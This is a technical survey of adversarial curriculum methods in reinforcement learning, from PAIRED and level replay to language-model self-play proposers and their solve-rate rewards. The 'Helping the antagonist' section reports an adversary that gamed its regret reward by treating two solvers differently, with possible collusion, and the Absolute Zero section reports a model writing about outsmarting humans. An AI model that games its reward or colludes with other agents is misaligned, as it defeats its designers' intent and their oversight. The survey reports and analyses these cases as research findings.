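In the maze experiments, a solver that reaches the goal at step M of a possible T earns:

R = 1 − 0.9 × (M/T)

A solver that never gets there earns 0. With T = 250, reaching the goal in 14 steps is worth about 0.95, in 56 steps about 0.8, and in 139 steps about 0.5. Suppose the antagonist takes the shortest route wherever there is one, and the protagonist can so far solve only the first of these four mazes:

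| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | PAIRED adversary earns | Minimax adversary earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial, 14 steps | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |
| Just out of reach, 56 steps | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Harder, 139 steps | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The PAIRED adversary gets the most reward from the 56-step maze, the easiest one that the protagonist fails. The minimax adversary gets the same reward from all three mazes that the protagonist fails, so its reward doesn't favour the two solvable ones. If the protagonist sometimes reaches the goal by luck in those two solvable mazes, the impossible maze gives the minimax adversary the most reward.

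*PAIRED* (Jaques and Dennis, 2021) explains the curriculum in the same way, starting with a perfect antagonist and a protagonist that scores 0 on everything. At first, the regret equals the antagonist's score, which is highest on the shortest mazes. As the protagonist learns each maze, the regret on that maze falls towards 0, so the adversary has to find a slightly harder one. The solvers' speed bonus has the same effect as the discount for longer tasks in Alice's reward.

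Without the bonus, every success would earn 1. The 56-step and 139-step mazes would both have a regret of 1, and the adversary would have no reason to start with the easier one. Regret would still rule out trivial and impossible mazes, but it would no longer rank the rest by difficulty. A real antagonist is still learning too, and it solves easy mazes more often than hard ones, which would probably restore some of that ranking. But if the antagonist can't solve a hard maze, the adversary earns 0 for it, just as it would for an impossible one.

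### The theorem and its condition

Dennis and colleagues' main theorem (Theorem 2) concerns the end of training. Suppose the protagonist, antagonist and adversary are in a Nash equilibrium, so that none of them can earn more by changing its policy alone. Suppose also that the adversary and antagonist are jointly a best response to the protagonist, so that they can't earn more by changing their policies together. Then the protagonist has a minimax regret policy, meaning that no other policy has a smaller worst-case regret.

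The proof treats the adversary and antagonist as one player, who chooses both a level and a way to play it. This player receives the regret and the protagonist receives its negative, so the game is zero-sum. By the minimax theorem, the protagonist's equilibrium policy minimises the largest regret that the combined player can achieve.

The joint condition is essential. Suppose there are only two mazes, E and X. Both solvers play E perfectly and fail X, and the adversary always sets E, so the regret is 0. The adversary can't gain by switching to X, because the antagonist fails it too. The antagonist can't gain by learning X, because X never comes up, and the protagonist can't gain because it already plays E perfectly. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though the protagonist can't solve X. The adversary and antagonist could increase the regret only if the adversary started setting X and the antagonist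 learned to solve it at the same time.

Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues still prove that, in equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist, so the regret on the chosen level can't be above 0. If any other level had positive regret, the adversary would have chosen it. The strength of this guarantee depends on the antagonist. In the example with E and X, the protagonist meets it by failing X along with the antagonist.

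Even a minimax regret policy may fail on some solvable levels, but a separate theorem of Dennis and colleagues gives conditions under which it won't. There must be a single policy that succeeds on every solvable level, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the spread of rewards among successes or among failures. Failing a solvable level then always incurs more regret than succeeding slowly. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) also relies on these reward conditions for its guarantee that the solver can handle every solvable level.

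The maze reward doesn't meet these conditions. Rewards for success range from 0.1 to almost 1, a spread of about 0.9, while the gap between the worst success and failure is only 0.1. For a reward of 1 − b(M/T), the condition requires b to be below 0.5, but the experiments used 0.9. This matters because the solver sees only a small patch of the maze and has to search for the goal, so no policy can take the shortest route every time. Failing a long maze where the best possible reward is 0.3 adds only 0.3 to regret, while a slow search in a short maze can add more. A smaller speed bonus would satisfy the condition and still give higher rewards for easier mazes.

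Both theorems describe equilibria, and neither shows that training reaches one. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents may not converge. They tested the joint condition indirectly with two variants, one using a population of solvers and the other just two, in which the best-performing solver at any time acts as the antagonist. They hoped this would keep a stuck antagonist from limiting the difficulty of the mazes. But it left the adversary with no fixed antagonist to coordinate with, and both variants did worse than standard PAIRED. That fits the theory, though the variants also changed how the algorithm computed regret.

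### The maze experiments

The mazes were grids of 13 by 13 open squares. The adversary placed the solver, then the goal, then up to 50 walls, and could see the whole grid throughout. The solver saw only the 5-by-5 area around it. For the minimax comparison, Dennis and colleagues kept the same adversary, removed the antagonist, and rewarded the adversary with the negative of the protagonist's average return. They also tested a minimax version with populations of adversaries and solvers, and domain randomization, which placed everything at random. They trained each method with five random seeds.

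Under PAIRED, the shortest path length of the mazes that the solver completed grew over training, as the adversary moved from short paths and few walls to longer paths and more walls. With both minimax versions, this length stayed close to the level reached with random mazes.

The curriculum depended on how the adversary built its mazes. In another design, where it chose the contents of the grid square by square, the average solved path was only about 2 steps long, compared with about 15 in the main design. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained adversary using the square-by-square design mostly produces impossible mazes. Regret is 0 for these mazes, so the adversary gets no learning signal until it happens to build a solvable one. Similarly, p(1 − p) gives no signal to a proposer whose tasks are all impossible.

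The second test used mazes that the solvers had not trained on, with ten trials for each of the five seeds. All the methods did well on the easiest test mazes, although minimax was already significantly worse on one with 50 randomly placed blocks. The gap was larger on two difficult mazes that a person had designed:

| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Minimax adversary | 10% | 0% |
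| Random parameters | 0% | 0% |

Each method had 50 trials on each maze, so PAIRED's 18% is nine successes. The ten trials for each seed all test the same trained policy, so the results are weaker evidence than 50 independent trials would be. Even the best method failed more than half of its trials in Labyrinth and more than four fifths in Maze. Jaques and Dennis write that PAIRED can "occasionally" solve these two mazes. The solvers in this test also learned from regret, whereas those in the path-length test learned from the environment reward, so no single configuration produced both results.

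The comparison with random parameters is weaker than it looks. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the original random mazes had a budget of 25 walls, while PAIRED's adversary had 50. When both had 50, PAIRED did worse than random mazes, which contained enough structure to train a solver that completed most of the test mazes almost every time. With 25 walls each and ten runs per method, the average test return over eight mazes was 0.4 for random mazes, 0.2 for PAIRED and 0.0 for minimax. The new tests weren't exact repeats, since they changed some settings and trained for far fewer steps (250 million with 25 walls and 500 million with 50, compared with 3 billion for the original PAIRED result). Still, much of PAIRED's original advantage over random mazes may have come from the extra walls. Its advantage over the minimax adversary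 holds up better, since the two used the same maze-building design in the original test and PAIRED also did better than minimax in the 25-wall test.

### When the adversary can overpower the solver

The other experiment used the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must hop forward. Here, θ is a sequence of extra twisting forces on the robot's joints, one set for each time step, and PAIRED applies the same forces to the protagonist and the antagonist. An adversary as strong as the robot can stop it from hopping. To give the minimax adversary a chance to be useful, Dennis and colleagues first trained the solvers without any adversary for 100 iterations. They then limited both kinds of adversary to a tenth of the robot's strength, raised the limit to full strength over 300 iterations, and kept it there for the rest of training.

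Once the minimax adversary had full strength, it drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary had the same strength, but overpowering both robots would have reduced its regret to zero, so it kept making the task harder while leaving it possible. When Dennis and colleagues changed the robot's mass and the friction, the PAIRED-trained policy held up better than the minimax-trained one. Limiting the minimax adversary's strength might also have kept it useful, but someone would have had to tune that limit by hand.

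## How regret-seeking proposers fail, and the methods that replaced them

PAIRED rewards its adversary with the gap between two solvers' scores instead of true regret. This gap can be large or close to zero for reasons unrelated to whether a level is worth practising.

### Helping the antagonist

If the adversary can treat the two solvers differently, it can widen the gap without designing a good level. Dennis and colleagues ran into this when they tried PAIRED on a robotics problem, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases in which learning systems behaved unexpectedly. The adversary could change the resistance of the robot's joints while the robot was moving. It appeared to detect which solver it was facing. It applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist, and training failed.

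Suppose both solvers would earn 0.6 under the same forces, so the regret is 0. If the adversary instead raises the antagonist's reward to 0.9 and lowers the protagonist's to 0.1, it earns 0.8 even though the solvers are equally good. The antagonist then practises a trivial task and the protagonist an impossible one.

The researchers never fully established how the adversary told the solvers apart. Dharna and colleagues suggest that once the two solvers had learned different habits, they passed through different states, so the adversary could tell from the robot's current state which solver was controlling it. The antagonist is also rewarded for regret, so it might have helped by returning to states that the adversary could identify. The account includes no measurements, so it shows that collusion can happen but not how often. An obvious protection is to fix the whole level before either solver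 plays it, as in PAIRED's mazes.

Even when the protagonist and antagonist play the same level, the adversary can choose levels that happen to suit the antagonist. Jiang and colleagues saw this in CarRacing, where the adversary draws a closed track by placing up to 12 control points and the solver drives a lap of it. Under PAIRED, the tracks gradually became simpler, and the protagonist ended up driving badly even on simple ones.

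*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) followed the same failure through training. The protagonist fell behind on early tracks and never caught up. Track complexity fell sharply after 2 million steps, but at 5 million steps the protagonist still couldn't drive simple round tracks, which the antagonist had learned with the same algorithm and the same data. Regret favours the easiest level that the protagonist fails, so in one sense the reward was working as intended. But the protagonist didn't learn from these levels, as it must for the reward to produce a curriculum.

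The antagonist can already drive these tracks, so Mediratta and colleagues had the protagonist copy it. They added a term to the protagonist's training that penalises differences between the two solvers' action probabilities. The idea comes from OpenAI's robot-arm work, in which Bob imitated Alice after failing her task. In a two-way version, the antagonist also copies the protagonist.

### When both solvers score the same

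The opposite problem arises when the antagonist stops improving. The protagonist catches up, the estimated regret falls to zero, and the adversary gains nothing by setting harder levels that the antagonist can't complete. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) found in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* that the estimated regret could also be too small at the start of training, when the protagonist and antagonist are equally bad.

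Their adversary built websites from 40 ready-made parts, such as text boxes, menus and product displays. Of these, 26 added something to the solver's instructions, for example a departure date to enter, and the other 14 mostly served as distractions. The solver earned 1 for completing the task and −1 for failing, with small adjustments during the task. Standard PAIRED failed to learn on these websites.

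Gur and colleagues first changed the regret so that neither solver had a fixed role. With R_A and R_P as the two solvers' returns, the adversary earns:

REGRET = max(R_A, R_P) − ½(R_A + R_P)

The flexible version of PAIRED uses half the absolute difference between the two solvers' returns. If the antagonist earns 0.2 and the protagonist 0.8, standard PAIRED uses a difference of −0.6, whereas the flexible version gives 0.3. The adversary can therefore earn a reward whichever solver is ahead, and the weaker solver always has a stronger one to catch up with. The change considerably improved performance on the websites. Similar variants had done worse than standard PAIRED in the original mazes, so the benefit seems to depend on the environment.

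The flexible regret is still zero when both solvers earn the same return. Gur and colleagues describe a shopping site with many things to click, only one of which leads to the account page. While the solvers are exploring, nearly every action is wrong, so both earn similarly low returns and the regret gives the adversary almost no information about what to change.

They therefore added a *difficulty budget*. The adversary has a fixed number of turns in which to add a part to the website, and on any turn it can choose SKIP and add nothing. Training minimises this extra quantity:

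R_best × Σ log π(SKIP)

Here R_best is the better solver's return, and the sum runs over the adversary's turns. When R_best is positive, minimising the product makes SKIP less likely, so the websites get more parts. When R_best is negative, it makes SKIP more likely, so the websites get simpler. This pushes the adversary toward more complex or simpler websites even when the two solvers score the same, which regret alone can't do.

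The budget improved both the flexible and the original version of PAIRED. Gur and colleagues tested the solvers on unseen login, address, payment, flight-booking and shopping sites at four levels of difficulty. With the flexible regret and the budget, success exceeded 80% at the easiest level. The adversary also began to use more of the parts that mattered to the task. A curriculum that added parts on a fixed schedule did better than flexible PAIRED at first but then fell back, because the websites kept getting harder whether or not the solver was ready. However, the budget relies on the designer knowing that more parts make a website harder, and many environments have no such simple measure of difficulty.

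### When the adversary stops exploring

The adversary can also get stuck because its own task is hard to learn. In maze environments, it receives no reward until it has finished a whole maze, and Mediratta and colleagues count more than 169 parameters in such a maze. They found that the adversary often narrowed its choices to a small set of designs before training ended. When it could place up to 60 blocks, its mazes became sparser as training went on. When the limit was 25 blocks, the two solvers earned nearly the same return during training, which left little regret to learn from.

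As a remedy, they gave the adversary and both solvers an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for spreading probability over many actions. The results below are average returns on 20 copies of Formula One tracks and average solve rates on 12 test mazes. The adversary generated none of these tracks or mazes. The last row gives the strongest competing method in each setting, either robust Prioritized Level Replay (robust PLR) or ACCEL, which select or edit levels instead of training an adversary.

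| Training method | F1 return | Mazes, trained with 25 blocks | Mazes, trained with 0–60 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 24% | 21% |
| With one-way copying | 129 | 18% | 49% |
| With two-way copying | 220 | 18% | 11% |
| With entropy bonus | 498 | 45% | 52% |
| With bonus and one-way copying | 386 | 59% | 47% |
| With bonus and two-way copying | 641 | 39% | 45% |
| Selection or editing | 531 (robust PLR) | 64% (robust PLR) | 61% (ACCEL) |

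The entropy bonus was the only change that helped by itself in all three settings. Two-way copying gave the best result on the racetracks when combined with the bonus, but it made the maze results worse than the bonus alone. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that where both solvers already do equally well, the antagonist does not need to copy the protagonist.

These results show that a trained adversary can compete with the newer methods, but only after much tuning. The best combination differed in each setting, and the researchers chose the strength of the bonus and the copying partly by performance on three of the test tracks and three of the test mazes. The maze results also come from only five runs per method, and the margins of error for the 52% and 61% in the last column overlap.

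### Regret that no solver can remove

All the remedies so far try to make the adversary better at finding regret. Beukman and colleagues show that regret can be the wrong thing to look for, even when the adversary finds it perfectly. In a T-shaped maze, for example, the goal might be at the end of either arm, and the solver can't see which. Reaching the goal earns 1 and choosing the wrong arm earns −1. The solver's safest policy is to guess, which earns 0 on average. Someone who knew where the goal was would earn 1, so the regret is 1, and practice can't reduce it.

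If a perfect regret-seeking adversary can choose between two such T-mazes and a set of ordinary mazes in which regret is never more than 0.9, it will choose each T-maze half the time and never set an ordinary maze. The solver then has a minimax regret policy but may be unable to solve an ordinary maze. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*. PAIRED's regret estimate can have a similar effect. If both solvers guess at random, the best of four antagonist runs averages 0.875 and the protagonist averages 0, so the adversary receives a reward of 0.875 for a level on which the antagonist is no better than the protagonist.

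To isolate the problem, Beukman and colleagues built a game without a maze. The adversary picks one of a few levels, the solver sees a single observation and takes one action, and a table gives the reward. In the first version, every level has its own observation, so the solver can learn the best action for each and regret falls to zero everywhere. In the second version, levels share observations in pairs, so no policy can be best on all of them. The adversary soon set only the two levels with the highest regret, and the solver stopped improving on the others, even though it could still have done better on them.

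Their refinement of minimax regret solves a series of games:

1. Train the adversary and solver until the solver has a minimax regret policy on the levels the adversary sets.
2. Fix the solver's behaviour in every situation that can arise on those levels, where a situation includes everything the solver has seen and done so far.
3. Remove those levels from the adversary's choices, and train again on the rest.
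4. Repeat until the adversary has set every level.

In the example, the first game deals with the T-mazes. The second leaves the solver's guessing there unchanged and teaches it the ordinary mazes, which look different. Beukman and colleagues prove that each game preserves the original worst-case guarantee, keeps regret the same on all earlier levels, and never increases the worst regret on the remaining levels. The final policy may not be the best possible on the remaining levels, because the solver must keep its earlier behaviour wherever it can't tell these levels from the removed ones.

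Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this by running only a few games, for example four, and giving each a fixed amount of training. They compared it with a regret-based method that also had access to the true regret. In one test, the solver had to pull the right one of 64 levers. The right lever earned 1 and any other earned −1, or 10 and −10 if the adversary hid the answer. Guessing a hidden answer at random gives an average regret of about 19.7, while the regret with a visible answer is at most 2. The regret-based method therefore trained almost entirely on hidden answers. On these, both methods were right about one time in 64, no better than guessing. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's solver always pulled the right lever, while the other solver failed because it had hardly trained on visible answers.

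In another test, the adversary could blindfold the solver in a maze, and almost always did. The solver still learned to get through many ordinary mazes, but the solver trained with ReMiDi did better.

Adding an entropy bonus to the adversary would bring back some of the neglected levels, but Beukman and colleagues point out that much of the training would still be spent on levels where the learner has nothing left to learn. ReMiDi requires checking whether a situation could have arisen on an earlier level. They could compute this exactly in their tests, but doing so may be impractical elsewhere. They also designed their tests to contain unavoidable regret, which they note hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that the usual estimates of regret are inaccurate, in which case a better estimate could make the problem worse.

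### Selecting levels instead of generating them

The main alternative to repairing the adversary has been to remove it. In Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), a method from 2021, a random generator produces levels, and a buffer keeps those with the highest scores. A level's score estimates how much the solver can still learn from it. In each episode, the solver plays either a new random level or one from the buffer. PLR updates the level's score after each visit, so it can drop a level soon after the solver masters it, whereas an adversary has to change its policy gradually over many updates.

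Jiang and colleagues connected this method to the theory behind PAIRED. They treated the buffer as a second proposer that selects levels for high regret, alongside a generator that has no preference. Suppose a fraction f of the solver's training comes from the buffer and the rest from random levels, and that returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺. In equilibrium, the solver's worst-case regret is within this distance of the best possible:

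2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − f)

If returns range from 0 to 1 and half the training uses random levels, the distance is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can't be more than 1 anyway. At f = 1 the distance is 0. In robust PLR, Jiang and colleagues therefore let the solver play new random levels only to score them, and updated its policy only on levels from the buffer. The guarantee assumes that the buffer maximises regret, and like PAIRED's theorem it applies only if training reaches an equilibrium.

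The solver in robust PLR learns from fewer episodes than the one in the original PLR, but it performed better. On the Formula One tracks, the improvement was significant even though half of its episodes led to no update. In the mazes, both versions of PLR outperformed the published PAIRED result with less than a twelfth of the training steps PAIRED used.

Jiang and colleagues also tried keeping the trained adversary and adding a buffer for each solver, in a method called REPAIRED. The solvers trained only on levels their buffers had selected for high regret. This prevented much of PAIRED's decline in CarRacing and gave significantly better results, but REPAIRED still did worse on the Formula One tracks than training on random tracks without selection. In these experiments, a buffer was more useful than a trained adversary.

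Replacing the adversary with a random generator also removes the incentive problem. The generator receives no reward, so it doesn't learn to favour easy levels or help one solver. PLR doesn't need an antagonist either. The score still determines which levels the solver practises, and a misleading score will fill the buffer with bad levels if the generator happens to produce them, but the generator doesn't learn to produce more of them.

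The drawback of selection is that it can only choose from the levels the generator produces. If useful levels are one in a million, the buffer may never contain one. Jiang and colleagues suggest that random search worked in their environments because only a few features of a level had much effect on regret, and they warn that it may fail in larger and more complex environments. A trained generator could learn which features make a level useful and combine them in new ways, whereas a buffer only stores individual levels.

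ACCEL, which Parker-Holder and colleagues introduced in 2022, recovers some of this ability by editing. It takes a level from the buffer, makes small random changes such as adding or removing a wall, and keeps the result if its score is high enough. Each edit can build on earlier ones, so a nearly empty room can turn into a complicated maze that a random generator would rarely produce in one attempt. Mediratta and colleagues found that ACCEL also did better than PAIRED on a two-legged walker crossing difficult terrain. When they replaced ACCEL's score with the gap between two solvers, the results got worse on both the walker and the mazes, so the score matters as well as the editing. Repeatedly editing levels and keeping those with high scores could in principle bring back part of the original risk, because edits that exploit a flaw in the score would survive and accumulate.

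### What the regret scores measure

These methods have no antagonist to compare the solver with, so they estimate regret from the solver's own results. The estimates use a value network, which predicts the return the solver will get from its current situation. The original PLR scored a level by the average size of the prediction errors, whether the solver did better or worse than predicted. Jiang and colleagues warned that this can favour policies with highly variable results, and they used two other scores:

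- *Positive value loss* averages the prediction errors over the episode but counts only those where the solver did better than predicted.
- *Maximum Monte Carlo*, or MaxMC, takes the solver's best return so far on the level and subtracts the predicted return, averaged over the episode.

Neither score can reflect a success the solver has never had. Suppose two mazes look the same from the starting square. The solver always takes the shortest route through the first and earns 0.95. It always fails the second and earns 0, though the best possible return there is 0.5. If both mazes come up equally often, the value network will predict about 0.475 at the start of either.

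| Maze | True regret | Positive error at the start | MaxMC at the start | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0 |
| Never solved, but solvable | 0.5 | 0 | −0.475 | 0 |

Both scores are higher for the maze that the solver has already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues found in *No Regrets* that this kind of error is common in practice, because the usual regret scores track the solver's success rate rather than its regret. A buffer that relies on these scores can therefore fill up with nearly trivial levels, which regret was supposed to prevent.

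Rutherford and colleagues instead choose levels by p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate on the level. This gives both mazes in the table a score of 0 and favors mazes that the solver sometimes completes. The method needs repeated attempts at each level and a clear definition of success. It also won't choose the second maze, which is solvable, until the solver has worked up to it through easier mazes. Unavoidable regret remains a problem, because a T-maze gets the highest possible score, as does the program that prints heads or tails at random.

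### Scoring a level by how much it changes the solver

A more recent method avoids estimating either regret or success. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, score a level by how far one training update on it moves the solver's parameters. The solver plays the level, the algorithm computes a trial update without keeping it, and the score is:

S = ‖θ_new − θ_old‖² / α

Here θ stands for the solver's parameters (in PAIRED it stood for the level's) and α is the step size. For a small update, the improvement on a level is approximately the gradient multiplied by the change in parameters. If the update follows the gradient exactly, the gradient equals the change divided by α, so the improvement is approximately the squared size of the change divided by α, which is S. Levels with high scores go into a buffer, as in PLR, and scoring them requires no extra episodes.

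Yuan and colleagues compared PACE with random levels, PLR, robust PLR and ACCEL, using ten runs of each. On 12 maze levels designed by people, PACE had an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) of 96.4%, and the next best was the original PLR with 80.8%. On much larger mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, PACE's solvers succeeded 72.3% of the time, well ahead of the others. In Craftax, a more complex survival game, PACE scored 0.694 and robust PLR 0.618, but their confidence intervals overlap widely (0.53 to 0.85 and 0.36 to 0.83), so the advantage is uncertain.

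The maze results are strong, but the comparison omits two important alternatives. Yuan and colleagues left a comparison with PAIRED for future work because it trains additional policies, and none of their four baselines selects levels by p(1 − p). It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from measuring parameter changes and how much from avoiding the faulty regret scores.

Yuan and colleagues present the derivation as motivation, not as an exact account of training. It concerns improvement on the level itself, which may not carry over to other levels, and it treats every parameter change as progress. When a solver guesses in a T-maze, for example, a lucky success may push a parameter up by one unit and a failure may push it down by one. The average change is zero, so the solver learns nothing, but the average squared change is one, so the T-maze stays in the buffer.

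## Language models that pose their own problems, and rewards based on the solve rate

A language model's solve rate on a question is easy to measure with a verifier, because the model can answer the question eight times and a program can mark each answer. In 2025, several research groups used this measurement to bring back the trained proposer, which the level-selection methods had removed. Their proposer is a language model that writes questions, and its reward depends on the solver's measured solve rate, s.

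Andrew Zhao and colleagues at Tsinghua University and two other institutions released *Absolute Zero* in May 2025. Later systems adapted its design and reward.

### One program, three kinds of task

In *Absolute Zero*, a single model plays both roles under different prompts, and a Python interpreter serves as the environment. Every task comes from a triplet: a program, an input, and the output that the program gives for that input. Take a program that squares a number and adds 1, with the input 3 and the output 10. It can lead to three kinds of task:

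- *Deduction*: the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- *Abduction*: the solver sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that produces it. Both 3 and −3 are correct here, so the interpreter runs the program on the solver's answer instead of comparing that answer with the original input.
- *Induction*: the solver sees several input-output pairs and a short description, and writes the program. The interpreter tests it on further pairs, which discourages programs that merely list the known cases.

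For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes the program and the input, and the interpreter computes the output, so the proposer never has to produce the answer to its own question. For induction, the proposer receives an existing program and writes new inputs and the description.

A training round has four steps:

1. For deduction and abduction, the proposer sees six earlier tasks of the same kind, drawn from a buffer, and a prompt asks it for something different.
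2. The interpreter runs each proposal. The data gate admits a program if it runs without error, uses no forbidden library and gives the same output twice.
3. The solver attempts the valid tasks, with eight attempts at each to estimate its solve rate.
4. The interpreter marks the answers, both roles receive their rewards, and one update changes the shared model.

The buffer starts with a single triplet, whose program returns its input. Before training begins, the model writes an initial set of tasks from that example.

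The forbidden libraries include two for hashing, which scrambles an input so that recovering it from the output is impractical. A proposer with access to them could easily write abduction tasks that no solver could complete. Apart from this ban, the gate does not filter tasks by difficulty. Every valid task enters the buffer, even if the proposer received no reward for it, so the solver also practises on some trivial and impossible tasks. The solve rate affects the curriculum only by changing what the proposer writes later.

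### The reward and the shared update

For a valid task, the proposer earns:

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

r = 1 − s otherwise

This is the simple reward for failure, except that impossible tasks earn nothing. With eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.875 for a task that the solver completes once and 0 for a task that it never completes. A proposal that fails the gate earns −1, so a trivial task is still better for the proposer than a broken one. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a badly formatted answer.

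GRPO compares each attempt with other attempts at the same question. *Absolute Zero* instead compares each reward with others for the same role and kind of task. Two roles and three kinds of task give six separate baselines:

advantage = (reward − average for that role and kind) / standard deviation for that role and kind

Suppose induction proposals earn 0.6 on average and deduction proposals earn 0.2. A deduction proposal that earns 0.4 gets a positive advantage because it earned more than the average deduction proposal. If the two kinds shared a baseline of 0.4, its advantage would be zero. The proposer doesn't choose which kind of task to write, so under a shared baseline, differences between the kinds would only add noise.

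This scoring rule also lets a single attempt at a trivial task shift the model's parameters, because the reward of 1 is above the solver's average. These shifts cancel out over many attempts, so the task adds noise to the solver's training but no useful direction.

### Results, and how much the proposer's training added

The researchers tested the models on three code and six mathematics benchmarks. The overall score below is the mean of the code and mathematics averages. "B" means billion parameters. Qwen2.5 is a family of open models from Alibaba, and its coder versions had extra training on code.

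| Starting model | Overall before | Overall after | Code gain | Maths gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 3.2 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | 3.6 | 22.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Most of the improvement was in mathematics, although every training task was about code. The models may already have had some of this ability. The 14B coder model started with a lower mathematics score than the 7B one (20.2 against 23.9), so its starting score probably understated what it could do.

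The best 7B score, 50.4, came from starting with the coder model. It was 1.8 points above that of Open-Reasoner-Zero, the strongest earlier model in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B, and from that starting point *Absolute Zero* reached only 46.8, 1.8 points lower. A method using curated problems also did slightly better on Llama, with 20.5 against 19.2. Self-written tasks came impressively close to human-curated ones in these two comparisons, but the claim to have beaten them depends on starting from the coder model.

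The researchers also removed parts of the system, using only the plain 7B model:

| Version | Code | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Proposer receives no training | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| Proposer sees no earlier tasks | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| No induction tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| Starting model | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |

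Training the proposer accounted for 1.4 of the 7.0 points gained, and showing it earlier tasks accounted for 3.0. When the proposer was not trained, it still changed during the run because it shares its parameters with the solver, but it was not rewarded for the tasks it wrote. The team concludes that proposer training helps but may not be the most critical part of the system. One explanation they offer is that learning two roles at once makes each harder.

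The researchers also report that the Llama model, while working on a task, wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment", mention several such instances, and conclude that these systems still need oversight. The instances expose a gap in the training signal, since the interpreter checks the final answer and the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning behind it. A few instances are not enough to show that self-play caused the behaviour.

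### Other ways to turn a solve rate into a reward

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, train a proposer to write mathematics questions without any verifier. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, which the system treats as correct. Here s is the share of answers that agree with the pseudo-label. The main part of the proposer's reward is:

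r = 1 − 2|s − ½|

This rises in a straight line to 1 at s = ½ and falls in a straight line back to 0.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule. Its proposer receives only a topic, such as algebra word problems. It earns a reward of 1 for a question that is neither too easy nor too hard, and 0 otherwise. A question is too easy if all the solver's answers agree and too hard if they all differ.

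Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, apply the idea to real software. The proposer breaks a working codebase and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. The solver sees the missing tests as a specification and has to repair the code. A series of checks confirms, for example, that the bug makes passing tests fail and that every file the proposer changed contributes to it. The proposer then earns:

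r = −1 if the bug fails the checks

r = −α if s = 0 or s = 1

r = 1 − (1 + α)s otherwise

The researchers set α to 0.8. The table gives each reward for a valid task after eight attempts, along with the variance s(1 − s) for comparison:

| Reward | s = 0 | s = 1/8 | s = 4/8 | s = 7/8 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero* | 0 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| *R-Zero* | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
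| Variance, s(1 − s) | 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0 |
| *Self-Questioning Language Models* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Self-play SWE-RL | −0.8 | 0.775 | 0.1 | −0.575 | −0.8 |

In *R-Zero* and the version of *Self-Questioning Language Models* shown here, s is the share of answers that match the most common one, whether or not that answer is correct. It can't be 0, because at least one answer always matches. If s is 1/8, all eight answers are different, which is why Chen and colleagues give no reward in that column. If the solver gives the same wrong answer every time, s is 1 and the question counts as trivial.

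For valid tasks, Self-play SWE-RL uses the same rule as *Absolute Zero* on a different scale. Multiplying the *Absolute Zero* reward by 1.8 and subtracting 0.8 gives every value in the last row. The two rules therefore rank valid tasks identically, but they treat invalid ones differently. In *Absolute Zero*, a trivial task earns 1 more than an invalid one, which is half the distance from an invalid task to the best possible reward. In Self-play SWE-RL, it earns only 0.2 more, or a tenth of that distance, so a proposer gains little by writing valid bugs until some of them have a useful difficulty.

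Chen and colleagues use another measure for programming problems. The proposer also writes five unit tests, which are small checks that run the solver's program on particular inputs. The proposer earns 1 if the program passes some of the tests but not all. This allows degenerate tasks, because if one of the five tests is wrong, a perfect program passes the other four and the proposer still gets the full reward.

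### What 1 − s with zero ends pays for

The *Absolute Zero* reward rises as the solver succeeds less often, but it is zero if the solver never succeeds. Because s is estimated from eight attempts, a very hard task often produces no successes and therefore no reward. The task with the highest average reward balances a low solve rate against the risk of no successes.

Let p be the true probability of success and n the number of independent attempts. The average of 1 − s is 1 − p. At s = 1 the formula already gives 0, so only s = 0 needs a correction. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and in that case the rule takes away a reward that would have been 1. The expected reward is therefore:

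E[r] = (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

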